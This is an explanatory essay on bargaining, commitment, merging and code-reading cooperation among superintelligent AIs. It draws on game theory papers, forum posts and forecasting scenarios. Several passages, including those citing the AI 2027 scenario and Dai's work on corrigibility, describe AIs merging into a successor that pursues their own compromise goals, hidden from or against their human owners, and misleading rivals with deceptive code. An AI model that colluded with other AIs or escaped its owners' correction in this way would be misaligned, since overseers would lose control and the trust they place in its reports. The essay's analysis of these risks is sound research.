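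The remedy for all these cases is credible commitment, a promise that others have good reason to believe. B could commit to not building the new weapons, or to compensating A for its weaker position. It could also give A some of the means to build the weapons, much as rising European powers sometimes let their rivals gain territory too. AIs might inspect each other's code to check which commitments are in place. They might also build a joint successor that carries out the agreement, called a value handshake, which the next section discusses.

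These methods have drawbacks too. In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't produce mutual cooperation, because the other side still gains by defecting. The promise has to depend on what the other side promises. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that such promises require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. The obstacles to disclosure that Clifton describes also apply, since early AIs may be unable to bind themselves or unwilling to take the time.

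A small improvement in agents' ability to commit to threats and promises could make conflict more likely. Clifton notes that an agent whose threats are more believable may make more of them, and some will lead to fights. The Center on Long-Term Risk found this effect in its game-theoretic models. Perfect commitment and disclosure, however, might prevent the conflicts that come from secrecy and broken promises.

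### Racing to commit

Commitments can also conflict. In the original example, suppose A binds itself to fight unless it receives 69. If B learns of this in time, it does best to accept 31, since a war is worth only 30 to it. But B could also bind itself to fight unless it receives 49, and then A would do best to accept 51. Suppose that if neither makes a commitment, each gets half of the 20 that peace saves, so that A receives 60 and B receives 40. The table lists A's payoff first.

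| | B waits | B commits to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 60, 40 | 51, 49 |
| **A commits to 69** | 69, 31 | 50, 30 |

This is a version of Chicken, with war in place of the crash. If A commits and B has waited, A gains 9. If B has committed too, A loses only 1, because the deal B would have left it was barely better than war. Each side should therefore commit unless it is at least 90% sure that the other already has. In the two peaceful equilibria, one side commits and the other waits, and each side prefers the one where it commits. In another equilibrium, each commits with probability 0.9, and they go to war 81% of the time. If neither had been able to commit, they could have settled for 60 and 40.

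*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how such incentives could push agents into committing too soon. An agent that cares only about the future consequences of its actions will give way to a rival's commitment if it can't change it, so its rivals gain by committing before it does. "Before" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Agents therefore have an incentive to commit before thinking carefully, and an agent that has altered its own code to bind itself may be unable to change its mind.

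Agents can end up fighting even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. For example, A might think it fair to share equally what peace saves, which gives A 60 out of a prize of 100, while B thinks each agent deserves half of any prize. If each commits to fighting for what it considers fair, their demands add up to 110 and they go to war.

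Making agents better at committing can't remove this problem, because their commitments work as intended. Publishing the commitments doesn't remove it either, because an agent that reads its rival's commitment before making its own has to give way. Clifton points out that agents will sometimes have to commit while still uncertain about what others have committed to.

A superintelligence would presumably see the danger and so have a reason to demand less. If A had committed to 61 and B to 41, a collision would leave each side 9 worse off than giving way, while a successful commitment would gain only 1. In equilibrium, each side would then commit 10% of the time, so war would break out only 1% of the time. But this doesn't explain why they would choose modest demands, since an agent that expects a modest demand from its rival can gain by asking for more.

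*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents are under little time pressure, because each can refuse to simulate the other until it has carefully chosen its own commitment. They can also design their punishments so that a small overlap in demands causes only a small loss. In the post's example, each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The same rule destroys much more when the demands are further apart. If both demanded 60%, each would end up with 20%, and if both demanded two thirds, nothing would remain.

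The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. An agent might sensibly make an exception for rivals that became immovable without knowing they would profit from it, since refusing them would deter nobody. But then becoming immovable without thinking could be a winning strategy after all, and the race could start again. The author still believes the rule could keep small overlaps from turning into disasters.

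Agents can instead refuse unfair demands some of the time. Clifton refers to a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. If B thinks A's fair share is 60 but A demands 65, B can accept with a probability just under two thirds and otherwise fight. A's expected payoff is then just under 65 × 2/3 + 50 × 1/3 = 60, so it gains nothing by demanding more than 60. B doesn't have to match A's commitment with an equally rigid one, and they still reach an agreement most of the time. But they fight in about a third of cases, even though they disagree by only 5 points.

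Agents could also agree in advance on what to do if their commitments conflict. Clifton suggests a hierarchy in which incompatible commitments at one level trigger another round of bargaining at the next. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain without leaving any of them worse off, have a similar purpose. These measures can reduce the damage, but agents can also disagree about which procedure to use.

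Miscoordination can make a war worse once it has begun. Goldstein gives an example in which both sides get 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one, but a side that shows restraint gets nothing if the other doesn't. People often limit wars by using obvious stopping points, such as a river or a rule against attacking civilians, but superintelligences might have no borders or civilians. However, Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve a problem like this if coordination were the only obstacle, since they could talk to each other. The same should be true of a few superintelligences, unless events move too quickly even for them.

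### Preferences that make fighting cheap

So far, A and B have cared only about their own payoffs. A spiteful agent also values its rival's losses. Suppose each side subtracts half of the other's payoff from its own. If they fight, A's 50 is now worth 50 − 15 = 35 to it. But any deal is also worth less to A, because B benefits from it, and A now needs a share of about 57 to prefer peace. By the same calculation, B needs about 37. The bargaining range shrinks from 20 points to less than 7, although war wastes as much as before. If each side subtracted the whole of the other's payoff, the only acceptable split would be 60 for A and 40 for B, and both would be indifferent between that split and war.

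Because the range is narrower with the milder spite, a disagreement of about 7 percentage points over A's chance of winning is enough to rule out any deal, compared with 20 points when there is no spite. A taste for risk has a similar effect. An agent that would rather take its chances in a war than accept a certain 70 would refuse every split that B would be willing to offer. An unforgiving agent might prefer to punish its opponent forever rather than accept any settlement but its favourite. Clifton considers the extreme cases, where an agent loses nothing by its own standards from conflict, quite unlikely, but milder versions could still increase the risk from secrets, broken promises and incompatible commitments.

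Developers might produce spiteful preferences by accident. If training rewards an agent for finishing ahead of its opponents, it can gain by hurting them or by improving its own performance. Evolutionary biologists have proposed similar explanations for spite in nature. An AI that learns its values from people might also copy their mistakes. For example, people in negotiations often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and an AI might mistake this error for a wish to see the other side lose.

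Disclosure and commitment are of limited use against spite, because A remains spiteful even if B learns about it. Clifton therefore suggests that developers look for training environments that reward spite and change them, and test their systems for signs of it. They would have to do this early, because a superintelligence that valued its rivals' suffering would have no reason, by its own standards, to give up that preference.

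### Is the universe a zero-sum prize?

Some people in online debates about AI doubt that the most ambitious agents would have anything to bargain over. Suppose agent A wants to fill the universe with orchids and agent B wants to fill it with computers that prove theorems. Every galaxy one gains is lost to the other. On this view, they are in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's equal loss, and any alliance will last only until one is strong enough to destroy the other.

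The usual reply is that a zero-sum game requires the payoffs to have the same total, not necessarily zero, in every outcome. If the whole universe is worth 100 to each agent, the total is 100 if either A or B gets it, but 0 if they destroy each other. Both would rather toss a coin for the universe, a gamble worth 50 to each on average, than die together. They would also rather avoid a war that burns energy both could have used. The game would be zero-sum if their goals were exact opposites, for example if A wanted as many orchids as possible and B wanted as few as possible. That would have the same effect as the complete spite described above.

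The appeal of fighting also depends on how much each agent values additional resources. An agent that values every additional orchid equally would value a 60% chance of the universe as much as a guaranteed 60% of it. But if each agent's utility is the square root of its share, the first galaxies matter more to it than the last. A 60% chance of everything is then worth only as much to A as a guaranteed 36%, and B's 40% chance only as much as a guaranteed 16%. Both would prefer any split that gave A between 36% and 84% to fighting, even if fighting wasted no resources.

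Defenders of the zero-sum view respond that mutual destruction is unlikely. They argue that one agent will eventually be able to remove the other with little loss to itself, and that whatever a fight over Earth destroys will be trivial compared with a galaxy. For agents that value every galaxy equally, this would make the bargaining range very narrow. If the damage to each side from a war were 0.1 instead of 10, both would prefer peace only if A received between 59.9 and 60.1, and a disagreement of more than 0.2 percentage points about the odds would rule out a deal. Yet some range would remain, and it is far from certain that a war between near equals would do so little damage.

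The point about shifting power is more serious, but it is about commitment and doesn't show that the game is zero-sum. If A and B expect one of them to become stronger but don't know which, they can agree now on shares that match each one's chance of doing so. Each would give up the hope of taking everything, and both would avoid the losses from a fight. The agreement would help them only if whichever became stronger could not back out.

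## Could they bind themselves to deals, or merge into one agent?

Suppose the theorem-prover and the orchid-grower want an agreement that neither can back out of. They could stay separate and trade under enforceable contracts, or become a single agent. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compares this to the choice facing two companies that want to work together.

Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses a company suffers because its managers and staff have aims of their own. The company has to supervise them for as long as it exists. Dai argues that AIs could largely avoid agency costs. Two AIs could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it everything they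 know and own. They would have to check its goal only once, during construction, because it would have no private aims to supervise afterwards. Dai infers that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

Minds that can't merge in this way could rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined goal. Caspar Oesterheld, writing about cooperation between distant civilisations, argues that agents get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. But someone has to confirm that everyone has adopted the new goal. Dai suggests using a trusted third party, but notes that if the population merges into larger and larger groups until only two remain, there is no third party left and the process may stop there.

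### Deals with an enforcer

Experiments on language models give some idea of how much enforcement adds to trade. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a board of red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour, and one player has red chips while the other has blue. Players who reach the far corner score 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and the others score nothing. The players could promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but nothing enforced these promises. The six models failed to keep 32% of them on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Not every failure was deliberate, since a player could run out of chips.

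The experimenters then let the players negotiate a contract before the game, listing the squares each would pay for. Software made the payments automatically, and a player who could not pay scored zero. These contracts raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not, the weaker player's average score rose by 68%, while the stronger player's score hardly changed. A superintelligence in the stronger position would presumably bargain harder.

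Plain-language contracts, which another model interpreted at each turn, did less well. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players finished in 79% of games with a software contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a plain-language one. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, so most players still had to make further trades. Players with plain-language contracts made half as many of these trades, and when they declined one, they nearly always cited the contract.

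Most of the models played each board only once, and all of them were far weaker than a superintelligence. The software contracts worked because neither player could tamper with the game, whereas two superintelligences with no higher authority over them would have to build their own enforcer.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes what this might involve. Three rival AIs agree to divide outer space, with one taking half and the others a quarter each, and they design a fourth AI to uphold the division. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and these must be new chips that can run nothing else, which take nearly a year to manufacture. For the first few months, the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast links between the remaining chips, because inspectors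 can easily check this. They restore the links once auditors can use tamper-resistant devices to verify that servers aren't training AI. The scenario is fiction, and the AI Futures Project thinks the deal could plausibly have collapsed instead. But it illustrates how much agents might have to give up at first to enforce a deal, even if they all prefer one to war.

### One agent with two goals

The three AIs in that scenario keep their own goals, but in a value handshake, agents build a joint successor that pursues an agreed mix of their goals. *Values handshakes*, a forum reference page, quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips meets one that wants thumbtacks, and both know that the first would win a war with probability 0.6. They replace themselves with a successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander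 thinks this has advantages over dividing up the universe, because the successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits best, without trading, and it presents a united front to outsiders.

For a smaller example, suppose the theorem-prover and the orchid-grower share a power station and can run it under one of three policies. The table lists how much each agent values each policy.

| Policy | Theorem-prover | Orchid-grower |
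|---|---|---|
| X: power only computers | 10 | 0 |
| Y: power only greenhouses | 0 | 10 |
| Z: warm the greenhouses with waste heat from computers | 7 | 7 |

Let w be the weight that their successor puts on the theorem-prover's utility, so that 1 − w is the weight on the orchid-grower's. The successor then scores the policies as follows:

- X: 10w
- Y: 10(1 − w)
- Z: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

Z has the highest score whenever w is between 0.3 and 0.7. Each agent then gets 7, compared with an average of 5 if they toss a coin between X and Y.

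Merging can spare the agents from having to enforce a bargain, but they must first bargain over the weights. The theorem-prover would like w to be slightly above 0.7, because the successor would then choose X. The orchid-grower would like it to be slightly below 0.3.

Weighting each side by its strength doesn't always work. Suppose the theorem-prover would win a war for the power station with probability 0.75, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. If w is 0.75, the successor chooses X and the orchid-grower gets nothing. The orchid-grower could expect 0.25 × 10 − 1 = 1.5 from fighting, so it would refuse to merge. A weight of 0.6 also doesn't necessarily produce a 60-40 mix. If a lump of steel can become either a paperclip or a thumbtack, and each AI values every additional item of its own kind as much as the last, a successor that maximises the weighted sum will make only paperclips. To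 get a mix, the two AIs would have to specify the mix itself as the goal.

The weights also mean nothing until the agents fix the scales of their utility functions. Suppose the orchid-grower writes its utilities for X, Y and Z as 0, 100 and 70 instead of 0, 10 and 7. Its preferences haven't changed, but with equal weights the policies now score 5, 50 and 38.5, so the successor chooses Y and the theorem-prover gets nothing. For the successor to choose Z, the agents would now have to set w between about 0.81 and 0.96.

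They could avoid this problem by first agreeing on an outcome and then finding weights that produce it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a suitable rule, which selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. Multiplying one side's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. If the theorem-prover would win a war with probability 0.6, having no deal is worth 5 to it and 3 to the orchid-grower. The rule then selects Z, where their gains are 2 and 4 and the product is 8.

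However, the rule favors the stronger agent. If the theorem-prover's chance of winning rises to 0.75, no deal is worth 6.5 to it and 1.5 to the orchid-grower. The rule then selects a lottery with about a 31% chance of X and a 69% chance of Z, which is worth 7.9 to the theorem-prover and 4.8 to the orchid-grower. Agents that expect to merge therefore have a reason to build weapons first, even if they never use them. They could avoid this waste by predicting how an arms race would end and bargaining as if it had already happened, but they would have to agree on the prediction.

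### When the two expect different things

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi helps explain why writers on mergers favour weighted sums. If the parties agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, a Pareto-optimal policy (one on the Pareto frontier) maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this is no longer true if the parties have different beliefs. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. But if it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, but a robot with fixed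 weights can't carry it out.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent instead shifts its weights towards whoever predicted its observations better. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 90% for Alice and 10% for Bob, and Alice gets the whole cake. Dai had suggested that a merged AI could average its parents' beliefs as well as their utilities. A robot that did this with equal weights would cut the cake in half, and Alice and Bob would both miss the better deal.

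A merged agent of this kind would in effect settle bets between its parents. Each would join expecting to win, and a parent whose predictions kept failing would lose its influence over the successor. It would then regret the merger, but would already have given up everything it could have used to resist. Superintelligences might have fewer such bets, because they could pool their evidence before merging. Critch and Russell assume that the parties still disagree even when each knows what the other believes.

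### Handing over control

Two AIs could merge by agreeing on a design for a successor, building it where both can inspect the work, transferring their resources to it in stages, and then shutting themselves down. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes such a merger between an American and a Chinese superintelligence. They design a successor together. Under international monitoring, each country then replaces its old AI chips with new ones that run the successor. The two governments believe that it will serve their people, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals.

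Transferring resources in stages makes betrayal unattractive. Suppose each side has 100 data centres and has converted 30 of them to run the successor, which upholds the deal. If one side then breaks the deal, it controls only its remaining 70 data centres and faces 130, made up of the other side's 100 and the 30 it has already converted. When the transfer is 90% complete, it would have 10 against 190. By that stage, if a side had secretly kept some data centres, the successor would be searching for them from within that side's own territory.

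Transferring first is less risky than it might seem, because the successor would fight for the victim of a betrayal. If each side starts with 100 data centres, and one has transferred 30 while the other has transferred none, the victim and the successor would together have 100 against the traitor's 100. But this works only if the successor is what both sides agreed to build. If the traitor has secretly made it loyal to itself, the victim would have 70 data centres against 130.

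### What could stop a merger?

The arrangement therefore depends on checking the successor. Dai expects this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and the two sides could make it easier still by choosing a design that is simple to inspect. In the 2026 scenario, though, the three AIs are not entirely confident that their enforcer has the right goals. Many of the world's leaders wrongly trust it because the AIs that designed it are far more intelligent than the leaders are. Superintelligences of very unequal ability could have the same problem, since the weaker one might be unable to find a flaw that the stronger one had hidden.

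Each side would also have to compare the risk with the benefits of staying separate. Suppose trade would give each agent 6, an honest merger would give each 7, and a corrupted successor would leave the victim with nothing. If an agent's chance of being the victim is p, merging is worth 7(1 − p), which beats trade only if p is below one in seven, or about 14%. If trade were worth 6.9, p would have to be below 1.4%. Dai's argument for merging assumes that trade would remain as costly for AIs as it is for companies. If superintelligences were also much better at writing and enforcing contracts, they would gain less from merging and would need to be surer of their successor.

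Present-day AIs could not merge in the way Dai describes, because they have no explicit utility functions to average. Their stated preferences can shift with the wording of the options. Defenders respond that advanced AIs might make their goals explicit to protect them from drift and manipulation. They also argue that agents don't need formulas to negotiate a compromise and build a successor that pursues it. *AI 2027* similarly argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence with a written specification can also align it with a treaty. This is plausible, but the AIs would have to solve the alignment problem for their successor before they could safely merge.

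Owners could be another obstacle to merging. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai considers a corrigible AI, meaning one that must let people shut it down or change how it works. It seemingly couldn't merge with an AI that wasn't corrigible or that answered to different people. If the first AI's owners could correct the merged AI, they would gain control of the second AI, and if they couldn't, they would lose control of their own. Dai fears that corrigible AIs would therefore lose out to AIs that are free to merge. The owners could join the negotiations and agree to control the merged AI together. But that would slow the merger down and protect them only if they understood what their AIs were building, which the governments in *AI 2027* do not.

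### Would they still need law?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks law matters more than shared values. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he compares living among robots far more capable than people to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property, whatever else the locals value. Hanson expects people could do well if the robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace among people who look, talk and act differently. These people only need to be similar enough to use those methods.

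Dai replies that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves, let alone law that also protects people, so preserving today's legal institutions would probably be futile. But in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson calls it implausible that all AGIs would merge into a single system and so escape the checks that competition provides.

Dai's reply is strongest if all the agents merge into one. If a thousand superintelligences merged into five groups, the groups would still need a way to settle disputes with one another. Even a complete merger would need enforceable rules until all the resources had been transferred.

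Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, accepts that AIs may eventually coordinate far better than people, but he expects this ability to grow gradually, so that power concentrates step by step and people can see the harm coming and respond. He also expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, so people would not have to solve the problem of a perfectly unified coalition. He argues that law, compromise and trade tend to arise even among agents of very unequal power, because they usually take fewer resources than fighting. A group that coordinates unusually well may therefore have good reason to keep using the legal system instead of overthrowing it.

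This argument is mainly about the transition and leaves open how far mergers would go later. Gradual improvement in the ability to merge could lead to sudden mergers. In the example where trade is worth 6, reducing the risk of a corrupted successor from 50% to 15% doesn't change what the agents do, but reducing it to 13% makes merging the better choice. Many agents with similar options could reach that point at about the same time. If their options varied widely, mergers would spread more slowly, giving institutions more time to adapt.

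## Can agents that read each other's code cooperate without an enforcer?

The deals described so far relied on something to enforce them, such as contract software, special chips or a joint successor. Two AIs might cooperate without such an enforcer if each could read the other's code and base its choice on what it read. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then decides whether to cooperate or defect. The programs form a "program equilibrium" if no player can gain by replacing only its own.

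Suppose the players meet only once, in a prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they couldn't read each other's code, both would defect.

### Programs that recognise their copies

Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs.

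Even a trivial difference between the two programs prevents cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two copies of CliqueBot that defect against each other because one player has added a comment, a note in the code that has no effect on what the program does. Two superintelligences from different developers would differ by much more than a comment. A player could give its program a list of other programs to accept, but it would have to work out in advance which ones to include, and its program would still defect against any it missed.

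### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program, FairBot, examines what the other program does instead of how its code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Both cooperating and both defecting would be consistent with that rule. Barasz and colleagues show that they cooperate, using an argument first found by Vladimir Slepnev.

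The argument relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that a proof system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove a statement P whenever it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". In this argument, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. It also yields a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, so the first finds that proof and cooperates. The second cooperates for the same reason.
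2. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the two programs' code, and the proof system can verify it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The reasoning behind Löb's theorem is short. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P is true". (Logicians have standard ways to build sentences that refer to themselves.) If L is provable, the system can prove both L and the fact that L is provable, so it can prove P. By step 2, P is then true. We have now shown that if L is provable, P is true, which is L itself. L is therefore provable, so P is true.

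The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Critch, Dennis and Russell, presents several counterintuitive results about such programs. One of its programs, CupodBot, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot's rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

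According to Barasz and colleagues, FairBots with different code can cooperate, even if their programmers used different programming languages or somewhat different proof systems. This makes FairBot a better model than CliqueBot for superintelligences with separate origins.

For a selfish player, FairBot's flaw is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. This defection is better for PrudentBot's owner but worse for the population, since the pair's total payoff falls from 6 to 5.

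### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run the other program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Oesterheld solves this problem with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and makes the same move.

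When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright. The program running that simulation copies its move, as does each program further up the chain, so both real programs always cooperate. If e is 0.1, a chain has ten programs on average, including the real one at the top.

An unconditional defector gets 5 with probability e and 1 the rest of the time, so it averages 5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e. At e = 0.1 this is 1.4, much less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. Unlike FairBot, Oesterheld's program can lose a little to a defector, averaging 0.9 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting.

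With these payoffs, an opponent can't gain by defecting at random as long as the probability e is at most a third. If e were 0.4, an opponent that defected at random a tenth of the time would average 3.01, slightly more than it would get by always cooperating.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In his program, the simulation takes the place of the previous round. He shows that other strategies for repeated games can become programs for a single round in the same way.

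The simulating program and FairBot can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld discusses this pairing in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022). The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so a proof that FairBot cooperates would yield a proof that its partner does too, which would make FairBot cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies, as before, that both cooperate. Two superintelligences could therefore cooperate even if one relied on proofs and the other on simulations.

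Simulation becomes harder with more players. In a group of three, each program simulates two others, and each of those simulates two more. At e = 0.1, every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so their number tends to grow instead of dying out. In a population of twenty, each would start about 17. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) generalises the method to larger groups. It works best if all the programs share random numbers, which they can use to stop every branch of the simulation at the same depth. A large population might therefore need some shared infrastructure, even if it had no enforcer.

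### Unfair deals can be stable too

Letting programs read each other's code creates other new equilibria besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a result that describes all the payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium. It shows that these programs can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs in which each player gets more than its guaranteed minimum, the payoff below which the others can't push it. In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 1, because a player can always get at least that much by defecting.

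In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published a similar theorem for conditional commitments, promises whose terms depend on what the other side promises. Such commitments don't have to be software. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) mentions company bylaws and government constitutions as other examples.

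The theorem covers very unfair deals. Suppose A's program defects 60% of the time and cooperates otherwise, while B's program always cooperates. Each program checks that the other is the one it expects, and defects if it isn't. A then averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, and B averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. B can't gain by submitting a different program, because A's program would then defect and B would get at most 1. A can't gain by switching either. On the rough measure of cohesion introduced earlier, this pair achieves 85% of the possible joint gains, although almost all of them go to A.

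Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to do the same. Reading code makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't determine whether the players will cooperate or on what terms. If A and B each submitted a program that defected unless its own player would get 4.2, both programs would defect and both players would get 1. A player that could make the other respond to its program would have a reason to submit one with greedy terms, which is how the commitment races described earlier begin.

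FairBot seems to avoid this problem because the prisoner's dilemma has one obvious fair outcome. But in the dispute over the solar array, both sides would rather accept any split that gave A between 50 and 70 than go to war. Two programs could use proofs to confirm that each would accept a 60-40 split if the other did, but their programmers would first have to choose that split over 55-45 or 65-35 without help from the proofs.

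### What can a program prove in limited time?

FairBot as first described can search through infinitely many proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. The 2016 paper on bounded agents proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, and two FairBots with large enough search limits still cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues made this theory more rigorous by specifying an exact proof system and checking their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The work took about two months and 159,000 lines of Lean, most of it written by Claude models.

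When FairBot meets CupodBot, FairBot defects and gets 5, while the trusting CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This result settles a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code produces the other program. Making the same exchange throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches succeed or fail together. The programs therefore always make opposite moves against each other. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

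PrudentBot causes more difficulty. To cooperate with another PrudentBot, it has to prove that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector. The partner would defect because its search for a proof of cooperation would fail, but proving that a search fails can take longer than the search itself. Duclaux and colleagues show that whether two PrudentBots with the same search limit cooperate or defect depends on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs, even though the original version with unlimited proofs cooperates. A superintelligence could search much further than any present system, but the difficulty applies to any limit the two sides share, however large.

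Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of programs in which those earning more than average became more common. The eight programs included FairBot, CupodBot, unconditional cooperators and defectors, and several that simulated their opponents. The population reached full cooperation from every random starting mix they tried, even though universal defection was also an equilibrium. When they added two more programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. This suggests that cooperation can prevail among programs that read code well. But the researchers chose which programs to include, and all of them were present from the start, so a program they left out might do better.

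### How much must they see?

Superintelligences may be willing to show only part of their code, or may be able to understand only part of what they see. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can freely change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the only possible equilibrium outcomes (with programs chosen without randomness) are those of the ordinary game without transparency. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A superintelligence that revealed 99% of its code would offer no reassurance if the hidden 1% could override everything else.

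Partial transparency can be enough for cooperation when what the players see is tied to what the programs do. Transparency here is the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes. How much is needed depends on how confident a program must be that it faces a suitable partner before it will cooperate. When programs required 80% confidence and the signals reflected how programs behave, full cooperation was impossible at 47% transparency, but every simulated population reached it at 48%. When programs required only 50% confidence, 14% transparency was enough. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

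These percentages apply to a population in which everyone knows the eight possible programs in advance. A superintelligence could design a program that nobody had seen before, so its partners would be far more uncertain at first. It may still be true in other populations that a more cautious agent needs to see more before it cooperates, and that a small increase in transparency can change the behaviour of the whole population.

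### Experiments with programs

The first attempts to play these games with real programs went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament on the forum LessWrong in which each program received its opponent's source code. Analysing that code was so difficult that the top three programs ignored it and played at random. A 2014 follow-up gave programs a safe, built-in way to simulate their opponents. The theorems show that suitable programs exist, but most entrants in an open tournament don't submit one.

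Language models can now predict some programs' behavior by reading their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the experimenters had removed comments and disguised the strategies' names. When they also replaced nearly every other name with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84%. The models were less accurate on strategies that involved chance.

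Reading doesn't have to be perfect to support cooperation. Suppose two players each cooperate if they judge the other to be a conditional cooperator, and each misjudges the other 12% of the time. In the standard game, each would average about 2.87 points, while an unconditional defector would average 1.48 against such a player. The defector would have to pass as a cooperator about 47% of the time to do equally well. But the strategies in the test came from a research library and weren't written to fool a reader. A superintelligence might be able to write code that misled its rivals much more often.

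In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. In each of ten stages, the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's previous one. One group of agents had instructions only to maximise their score. A second had to do so without deception, and a third could deceive opponents where it helped.

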